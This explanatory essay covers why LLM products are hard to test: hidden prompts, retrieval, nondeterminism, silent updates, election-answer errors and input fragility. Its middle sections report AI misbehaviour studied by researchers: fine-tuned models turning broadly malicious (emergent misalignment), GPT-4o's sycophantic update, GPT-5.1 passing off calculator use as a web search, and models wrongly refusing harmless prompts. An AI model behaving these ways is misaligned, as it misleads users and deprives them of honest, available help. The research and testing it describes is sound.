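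## What the surrounding product hides

Interpretability researchers usually study a model by itself, but customers use it inside a product. When a voter in Arizona asks a chatbot for the deadline to register, other software processes the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the voter. Any of this software can change what the voter reads.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a product built on an LLM into three layers. The outer shell connects the product to its users and tools, a middle layer assembles the prompt, and the core contains the model and the software that runs it. Behaviour becomes less predictable and testing more expensive towards the core. Ordinary software tests work well on the shell but badly on the core, because a test that compares the output with one expected text will fail many good answers.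 Faults can also spread between layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt, and the strange answer that results will look like the model's mistake.

### The path of one question

The product first adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the vendor places before the user's question. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) find in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nearly all commercial chat products use a hidden system prompt, and that Claude is among the few whose vendor publishes any part of it. Some products also add details from the user's earlier conversations, so two testers who type the same question may send different prompts. A tester inside the company can log the complete prompt, but an outside tester sees only the question they typed. They could ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, but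 could not check whether the reply was accurate.

The next step is retrieval, in which the product searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval matters for facts such as a voter registration deadline, which may have changed since the model was trained. Anthropic tried more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that its model Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. An inside tester can count searches this way and read everything they returned. An outside tester often gets a list of citations, which identifies some pages but doesn't show which passages reached the model or which pages the search missed.

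Retrieval can also change while the model stays the same. In an update dated 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Anyone who had tested ChatGPT's answers about voting deadlines before the change would need to test them again.

The product may also choose between models. Techdirt, a technology news site, describes guardrails in Claude Fable 5 that drop a user to another model if they detect possible misuse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its benchmark scores for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", so each score may combine the work of several models. The company's logs can record which model answered, but without a notice on the screen, an outside tester has to guess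 from the quality or style of the answer.

If the voter asks how many days are left, the product may call a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a system with a calculator did better at arithmetic than its model did alone. Nobody outside a closed product can tell how much of its behaviour comes from the model, which they call the credit assignment problem. A tester with inside access can switch the calculator off and ask again, but an outside tester who sees only correct sums may expect the model to be equally good with numbers when it doesn't call a tool.

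Filters check the question, the answer or both, and can block or alter the text. If the voter gets no answer, a filter may have blocked it, the model may have declined, or the search may have failed. Each cause needs a different fix, but all three can look the same on the voter's screen. A tester with inside access can find out which component stopped the answer.

The hardware is the hardest part for outsiders to see. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Each needs its own adjustments, but the company aims for the same quality on all of them. Customers can't see which chip handled their request, even though the chip and its software can affect the answer.

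### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, where chance plays no part in the choice of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

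The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1000 + 4 to 1000, because 1004 needs four digits. Adding another 4 would again give 1000. If the computer added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1000 + 8 would round to 1010.

The calculations that produce an LLM's answer normally don't depend on which of a chip's many parallel processors finishes first. Engineers at Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result every time. The company rejects the common explanation that the order of calculations in LLMs varies because processors finish at unpredictable times.

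The answers differ because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, to save time. The software divides up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers can drift further apart. The number of other people using the service therefore affects the voter's answer, even though none of their text reaches the voter.

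The engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewrite made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two rewritten versions, which the engineers had not tried hard to speed up.

Vendors and anyone who runs an open model can use this fix, but outside testers of a commercial service can't. Michaelov and colleagues report that the developer interfaces they looked at offered no fully deterministic setting. A single answer at temperature zero is therefore only one of the answers the service might give. The vendor may also fail to reproduce a fault that a tester reports, even with the same prompt and settings.

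### Faults that the company's tests missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a tester who started 50 separate conversations had about a one in three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

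The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. It had been hiding a deeper fault in the shortcut, which could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

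Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often finishes a task despite an isolated mistake. The evaluations also gave noisy results. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

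Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because complaints kept increasing, and examples from users helped its engineers separate the three faults. They reduced the third to a short program that gave wrong results on Google's chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. They never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. Anthropic announced the full explanation in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. In this case users had the best evidence that something was wrong, but only the company had the access needed to find the cause.

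Anthropic's postmortem from the following spring, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), traces complaints about worse answers to three changes in a different part of the product. One altered how much Claude Code, the company's programming tool, reasons by default. Another was meant to make caching more efficient but dropped the model's earlier reasoning. The third edited the system prompt to make answers less wordy. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs. Someone testing through the API would therefore have missed the problem Claude Code users were complaining about.

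### Silent version changes

Vendors also replace the model itself, sometimes under the same name. ChatGPT changes regularly, and Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. When they wrote, GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change with each release. They cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which performance at identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60%.

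A test result is therefore evidence about the product on the date of the test. Suppose a chatbot gave the right Arizona deadline in March and a wrong one in June. The vendor might have changed the model, the system prompt or the search, or the product might have given the wrong answer occasionally all along. An inside tester can look up what changed and rerun the March version, but an outside tester may be unable to, because vendors retire old models. Both GPT-3.5 versions in the 2023 comparison are gone, so nobody can repeat that part of the work.

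Michaelov and colleagues say vendors could largely solve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances that they do both. They know of no vendor that does all of this. Until one does, they advise researchers to record the approximate version and the date of each test. Readers can then at least tell when they definitely shouldn't assume the product still behaves the same way.

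### Testing chatbots on voting information

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of more than 150,000 answers that seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, gave to voters' questions before the 2026 midterms. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

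Error rates like these can depend on how testers reach a chatbot. In January 2024, about 50 experts asked five AI models common election questions through the vendors' developer interfaces, according to an article in the Las Vegas Sun. The article warns that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbot websites. Testers can check for a difference by repeating some of their questions on the website soon afterwards.

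Claude's high error rate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that its models searched the web for more than nine in ten midterm questions. The searches may have returned outdated pages, or the models may have misread good ones. The two tests may also have used different models, settings or kinds of question. Anthropic could check its logs of the wrong answers, but outsiders can't.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Spanish speakers got worse service, but here too the results don't show whether the filters, the search or the models were responsible.

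### What companies could disclose

A vendor has, or could keep, a record of almost everything that happened to the Arizona question: the full prompt, the pages retrieved, the model that answered, the tools it called and any filter that acted. Withholding this information is secrecy in Burrell's sense, and disclosure would end it. Even the company doesn't know about other problems, such as the misrouted requests of August 2025, until somebody investigates, but ordinary engineering can uncover them. If the model received a clear question and a page with the correct deadline and still wrote the wrong date, however, disclosing the records won't explain the mistake.

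AI companies disclose much less than they could. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 items of information. The latest edition covers 13 companies, whose average score is 41 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and 40 according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The first figure is 17 points lower than a year earlier, although the researchers also made several criteria stricter. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

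Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a good transparency score. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs, and they scored 32 and 26. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Fuller disclosure is possible, since Mozilla also mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code.

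How much has to be open depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Michaelov and colleagues compare closed products, which only return text, with models whose weights are public:

| Aim of the research | Closed product | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the model can be separated from the product | Enough |
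| Explain behaviour from outputs | As above, and only with information that vendors usually withhold | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | Not enough | Sometimes, but may also need the training data or code |

The product withholds information such as the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor would want to know how likely the second-best answer was. A chatbot can give a percentage if asked, but it may not match the probability the model computed.

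Some outside testers now get more access than an ordinary customer. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes how six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work with Anthropic's hardware and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

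Testers without such access can still show that a fault exists. One wrong deadline, saved with its date and prompt, proves that the product can give a wrong deadline. They need a version that doesn't change during testing to measure how often this happens. To show that the model caused the error, they also need a way to run the model without the rest of the product.

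## Why failure modes are hard to anticipate

To catch a chatbot giving wrong voting deadlines, a tester first has to think to ask about them. Testers start from guesses about where a product is likely to fail. For ordinary software, these guesses come mainly from the specification, the branches in the code, the mistakes programmers tend to make, and the history of similar products. Each of these sources helps less when a system learned its procedure in training.

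### Where testers get their guesses

Testers search a product's specification for demanding or ambiguous requirements, because programmers often get these wrong. If a payroll program must round to the nearest penny, for example, a tester tries amounts that end in exactly half a penny. AI companies write specifications too, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Such a document helps testers recognise a fault. But nobody turned its requirements into code one at a time, so testers can't tell from reading it which ones the model is likely to break.

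A branch is a point where a program does different things depending on a condition. If the code checks whether a customer is at least 18, a tester tries the ages 17 and 18. An LLM has no written branches of this kind, and its code puts medical questions and jokes through the same sequence of calculations. Trained models still switch abruptly between kinds of behaviour, sometimes for reasons no programmer would have chosen. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model had the sum right, but something in the wording triggered the habit of contradicting the user.

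Programmers also repeat the same mistakes, such as counting one item too many or forgetting that a list can be empty. Testers check for these in almost any program, and can still do so in the software around a model. For the model itself, the nearest equivalent is a mistake in the training data. Murray and colleagues point out that developers assemble the later stages of training from separate chunks of data, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that a chunk can also teach accidental patterns. If the coding examples use unusually formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. When a user sent GPT-5.1 a few sentences about what to do in different weather, each beginning with "if", it replied with a program. A tester with access to the data could look for such patterns, but any large dataset contains a vast number of them, and most are harmless.

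The history of similar products is probably the most useful of the four for LLMs, because many LLMs share faults such as inventing facts, but it is less reliable on details. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for harmless prompts that a model would wrongly refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused all 75 of the prompts the search produced for it, but Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company and generation, wrongly refused only 1%.

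### Behaviour nobody aimed at

Training examples show a model what to do but rarely show where the behaviour should stop. Many rules can fit the same examples, and developers can't choose which one the model learns.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They briefly trained GPT-4o further, a process known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

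In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. After being fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Wrong advice about health, law and several other subjects also made the model broadly malicious, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by reading the training data, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

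Reported rates of misalignment vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. These results are hard to reconcile, although the studies may have used different data and thresholds for calling an answer misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment.

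The outcome also depends on when the fine-tuning happens. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned in a model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% in one fine-tuned on scatological preferences. An earlier study it cites found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Someone who inspected the three datasets would probably have predicted the reverse order.

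A single rate also leaves out what kind of misbehaviour to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same score on a standard set of eight questions can misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues also noticed that their models trained on bad code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

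### From explanation to prediction

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the misbehaviour inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which, like the transcoders used in circuit tracing, re-expresses a model's activity as more readable features. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and strengthened or weakened each one to test its effect. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

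Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. When the model is fine-tuned on insecure code, making a malicious character more active is an easy way to make that code more probable, and the character's other habits come with it. Another explanation is that fine-tuning removes earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues have evidence that this does not fully explain the misalignment, because a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version when they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

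The persona account helps explain the result, but it would not have been enough to predict it. A model that contains malicious characters could also have learned to write insecure code while staying polite about everything else.

The toxic persona feature works better as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment in ordinary tests. Misbehaviour showed up at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But they had to train a model before they could measure the feature, and they had found it using questions already known to draw out the misbehaviour. When they left those questions out and looked only at activity on the training data, the feature was still among the 100 that had increased most, but someone would then have had to recognise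 its importance. Wang and colleagues leave it to future research whether the method can find problems before they appear.

Later researchers tried to predict the misbehaviour itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning. These measurements accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how well-behaved the answers were afterwards, but the researchers needed scores from fine-tuned models to work out the relationship.

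Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple formula linking misbehaviour on the subject of the training to misbehaviour on another subject:

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *p* is the rate of bad answers on the training subject and *q* is the rate on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope *β* shows how strongly the behaviour spreads. With the made-up values *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.6, a model that gives bad medical advice 50% of the time would give bad DIY advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to 54%.

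Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the formula to four of their five models and used it to predict the fifth. The typical prediction accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer who already knows what to measure can get a useful estimate this way, but has to fine-tune and test several models first.

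A model's behaviour after training is hard to predict from the training data alone. To predict which hidden preferences a dataset would teach, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's internal activity over the dataset and added the result to its activity while it answered test questions. The method predicted that the model would name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 22% of the time, up from 9.4%, but after training it did so 98.4% of the time. The prediction for pandas was close, at 25.8% compared with an actual 30%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the actual figure fell to 3.4%.

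Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked AI models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure mode, such as deception. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51%, both close to chance. The researchers then built a forecaster that combines an AI model's reading of the data with how common each failure mode is and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on models and datasets it had not seen. However, someone still has to name the failure mode first, and the paper leaves unknown ones to future work. For example, few people before 2025 would have thought to ask whether training on insecure code could lead a model to recommend bank robbery.

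### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Companies can also miss a failure mode that they know about. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

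The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably increased sycophancy further.

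Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured it.

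OpenAI had good test results, but its expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes OpenAI's account at length, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the experts' impressions (Willison, 2025). The user trial was especially weak evidence here because people tend to like being flattered, so flattery can register as an improvement in a test that measures whether users are pleased.

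OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release based on expert impressions even when the metrics look good. It had already acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Researchers have since produced a similar effect on purpose. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a study in which training models to be warmer also made them sycophantic and much more prone to errors.

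### Learning from a failure afterwards

Testers can try to learn from faults they didn't foresee, but sometimes even the developer can't explain what went wrong. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed incidents involving its AI agents for which it said it had no satisfying explanation.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) that this will be a common problem. He compares LLMs with aircraft. After a crash, investigators read the flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage to find the cause. LLMs, he says, have no equivalent of a flight recorder. If an LLM contributed to an accident, investigators may be able to show which output caused the damage, but they may not be able to tell which instructions or internal states produced that output, so they have less to learn from.

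This last claim is too strong for a model that an organisation runs itself, because the organisation can log a run and, if its software allows, repeat it exactly. It can also rerun the model with one sentence of the prompt removed, whereas air crash investigators can't repeat a crash with one part changed. A commenter on Schliesser's post similarly says that a strange answer can be tested with related questions, and adds that the chain of thought often helps. The commenter had asked a model to flag explicit sex in stories, and it didn't flag a romantic scene. In its chain of thought, the model had written that the instructions mentioned only explicit sex, so the commenter could see how to reword them.

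Even so, rerunning the model answers only part of Schliesser's objection. If removing a sentence from a prompt prevents a wrong answer, the investigator has learned something about that prompt, but needs more tests or a better understanding of the model to learn which other prompts are dangerous. A crash investigator who finds a low airspeed on a flight recorder can apply the lesson to other aircraft, because they know why wings stall.

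Murray and colleagues sometimes made more progress by tracing failures to the training data. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all the data from its later training. Their tool looks for a feature of the prompt that also appears alongside the unwanted behaviour in that data. Many of the failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation, and the researchers checked causes by changing the data. A developer can use such a finding to look for the same problem elsewhere. Outsiders rarely have the training data needed to trace a commercial model's failures this way.

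Companies can also look for failures before release by replaying old conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's answers from recent ChatGPT conversations and having a new model answer instead. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the typical estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. When rates changed substantially, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

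The replays would also have exposed a new failure mode in GPT-5.1, which used its browser as a calculator and presented this to users as a web search. This is good evidence that realistic conversations can reveal faults nobody had thought to test for. But OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and people may use a new model differently from the old one.

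### Catalogues and automated search

Testers can also work from a list of known failure modes. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fifteen, divided into failures of reasoning, of input and context, and of the surrounding system. Some entries immediately suggest a test. For example, a long conversation can push early instructions out of the text the model receives, so a tester can give an instruction at the start, talk for an hour and check whether the model still follows it. Other entries, such as hallucination, are so broad that they give little idea of where to begin. The list has no entry for sycophancy or emergent misalignment.

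Automated search can make such a list more specific. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, distinguish a failure case, which is one wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a group of wrong answers with a common cause. Their program starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has an AI model write new ones. It can move to a new topic or write variations on a question that has already caused trouble. To choose which earlier question to build on, it gives each one the score

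*p* + *β*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *p* is the share of follow-up questions that the model got wrong, *n* is the number of follow-ups so far, *N* is the number for the branch of the search that the question belongs to, and *β* sets how much the program favours neglected questions. Suppose that *β* is 1 and *N* is 12. A question with 5 failures in 10 follow-ups scores 1.00, and one with no failures in 2 follow-ups scores 1.11. The program tries the second question again, because two attempts are too few to rule it out.

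The program then groups the failures by the question and a description of the error, so two chemistry questions can end up in different groups if the model got them wrong in different ways. Another AI model compares typical failures in each group with similar questions that the tested model got right, and describes the group's failure mode.

This found many more groups than the benchmarks did:

| Model | Groups of failures from benchmarks | Groups of failures from PROBELLM |
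|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |

Few of the groups overlapped, and a new test question cost less than ten cents. But the grouping was imprecise, with a noise rate of 37% for Llama-3.1-8B, although two older methods had rates of 61% and 77%. The groups are also based on similarities between texts, so testers still need to check whether the members of a group share a cause. The program needs questions with a verifiable answer, so it could not have found the flattery in GPT-4o.

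Murray and colleagues built a search tool that can handle open-ended behaviour. A tester describes a type of failure, such as ignoring a user's distress, and the tool combines features of prompts until it finds combinations that cause that failure. The tool needs a description of the failure, and nobody had one for emergent misalignment until Betley and colleagues came across the behaviour.

Catalogues of failure modes also go out of date. Huang and colleagues compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that failures became concentrated in fewer, more specialised areas, such as fine details of atomic physics. A tester who relies on an old list may spend most of their time on faults that developers have already reduced.

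A catalogue of past failures can't show how many failure modes are missing from it. With ordinary code, a tester can count the branches that no test has reached. But nobody has a complete list of an LLM's possible failure modes, so a short catalogue may mean that the model has few faults or that people haven't looked very hard.

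## How small changes in the input change the result

An LLM may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone words it slightly differently, so testers can miss a failure even after thinking to test for it. Input fragility is a large or unexpected change in behaviour after a small change to the input. A change is small if it would make no difference to a competent person doing the same task. Adding a space, using a synonym or typing in lower case would normally qualify.

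Fragility is easy to confuse with variation between identical runs. The same prompt can get different answers because the software draws tokens at random and, even at temperature zero, because rounding can vary on shared servers. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes sensitivity to wording as a difference between distributions of answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot, asked whether a customer can return an opened game, says yes in 60% of runs. If a rewording of the question also gets a yes in 60% of runs, the chatbot varies between runs but the wording has no effect. If the rewording gets a yes in only 10% of runs, the chatbot is also fragile.

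### Measuring the two effects separately

A tester who tries each wording only once can't tell these two cases apart. In the first case, the two answers would disagree 48% of the time even though the wording makes no difference. The tester has to run each wording several times and compare how often each answer appears.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures run-to-run variation and sensitivity to wording separately. For the first, it asks a model the same question ten times in the same words and takes the standard deviation of the answers. For the second, it sets the temperature to zero, asks the question in 30 versions and again takes the standard deviation. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from the second measurement, but not the part that comes from the servers.

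*Brittlebench* (2026) instead splits the total variance in a model's results into three parts. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*] | *D*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *D*, *P*)]

The variance in a model's results can be split into parts that come from differences in question difficulty, from wording, and from differences between identical runs. If a model always answers a question correctly with one wording but only half the time with another, the total variance for that question is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the wording and 0.125 from the runs. *Brittlebench* uses a simpler split for its main results that doesn't separate out the runs, so it treats its figure for wording as an upper limit.

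The shares of variation that come from the prompt and from repeated runs depend heavily on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. Most of the rest came from the choice of model.

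### Bach's apple pie experiment

In *Seriously Testing LLMs*, James Bach (2025) describes a test he designed for both kinds of inconsistency. LLM Aggregated Retrieval Consistency (LARC) checks how consistently a model can pull information out of a text. The tester asks the model at least ten times to list everything of a certain kind in the same text, such as people's names. The tester then takes every item that appeared in any of the lists and asks the model, again at least ten times, whether that item is really in the text. A consistent model would give identical lists and confirm every item.

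The method is useful because it needs no external oracle. A tester can see that the model has contradicted itself without knowing which names are in the text. The drawback is that it takes many calls. Bach needed 1,420 to test how one model, at one temperature and with one kind of prompt, picked out the noun phrases in a single press release.

*Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (Bach, October 2025) reports a larger experiment. Bach tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, a Llama model and a Gemma model at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, using two versions of the prompt. Each model had to list the ingredients in an apple pie recipe from a text that also contained recipes for pumpkin pie, French onion soup and beef Wellington. The experiment took 6,310 prompts, most of them confirmation questions, because every item on any list needed its own set.

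The shorter version, which Bach calls the soft prompt, asked for every unique ingredient in the apple pie recipe. The matching true-or-false confirmation question asked whether a given item was listed as an ingredient in that recipe. The "hard" version added two sentences before each of these, telling the model that the text was a set of recipes and that it should ignore all except the one in question. A person would have learned nothing useful from these sentences, because the soft prompt already named the recipe.

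Bach scored the lists with a miss rate. If *N* lists contain *U* different items between them, a perfectly consistent model would have named *U* × *N* items in total. If it actually named *F*, the miss rate is

1 − *F* / (*U* × *N*)

Suppose ten lists all contain the same 13 ingredients, and one of them also wrongly includes garlic. There are 14 different items, so perfect consistency would mean 140 mentions. The lists have 131, which gives a miss rate of 6.4%. All nine misses come from the lists that correctly left out garlic. If all ten lists had included it, the miss rate would have been zero. The miss rate therefore measures only consistency, and a model can score perfectly by making the same mistake every time.

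The second measure, repudiation, is the number of times the model denied an item it had listed earlier, divided by *U* × *N*. This measure also needs careful interpretation, because a model that wrongly listed garlic is right to deny it later. A third measure, ambivalence, is the share of items the model missed or repudiated at least once.

With the soft prompt, most models also listed most of the ingredients from the other three recipes. Only GPT-4.1 kept to the apple pie. The two extra sentences in the hard prompt greatly reduced the miss rates of Gemma and GPT-3.5. They helped Llama keep to the right recipe at the two lower temperatures, but seemed to have no effect at 0.8. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 was slightly less consistent with the hard prompt than with the soft one.

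The confirmation questions gave stranger results. Llama denied every item it had listed, whatever the prompt or temperature. GPT-3.5 did the same with the soft prompt, but with the hard prompt it confirmed many of the items, with no pattern that Bach could see. GPT-4.1 never contradicted itself.

With the hard prompt, Gemma confirmed every ingredient it had listed except egg, which it denied every time. With the soft prompt, it listed egg all ten times and never denied it. The apple pie recipe does include an egg, beaten and brushed on the crust. Two sentences that added no information reversed the model's answer about egg. Conversely, Gemma denied granulated sugar with the soft prompt but not with the hard one.

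Random variation is a poor explanation for this difference, because each prompt produced the same answer every time it was run. A tester who had repeated only one of the prompts might reasonably have taken its answer as settled. Cox and colleagues make the general point that a model's apparent certainty about one wording may not reflect its certainty about what the wording means.

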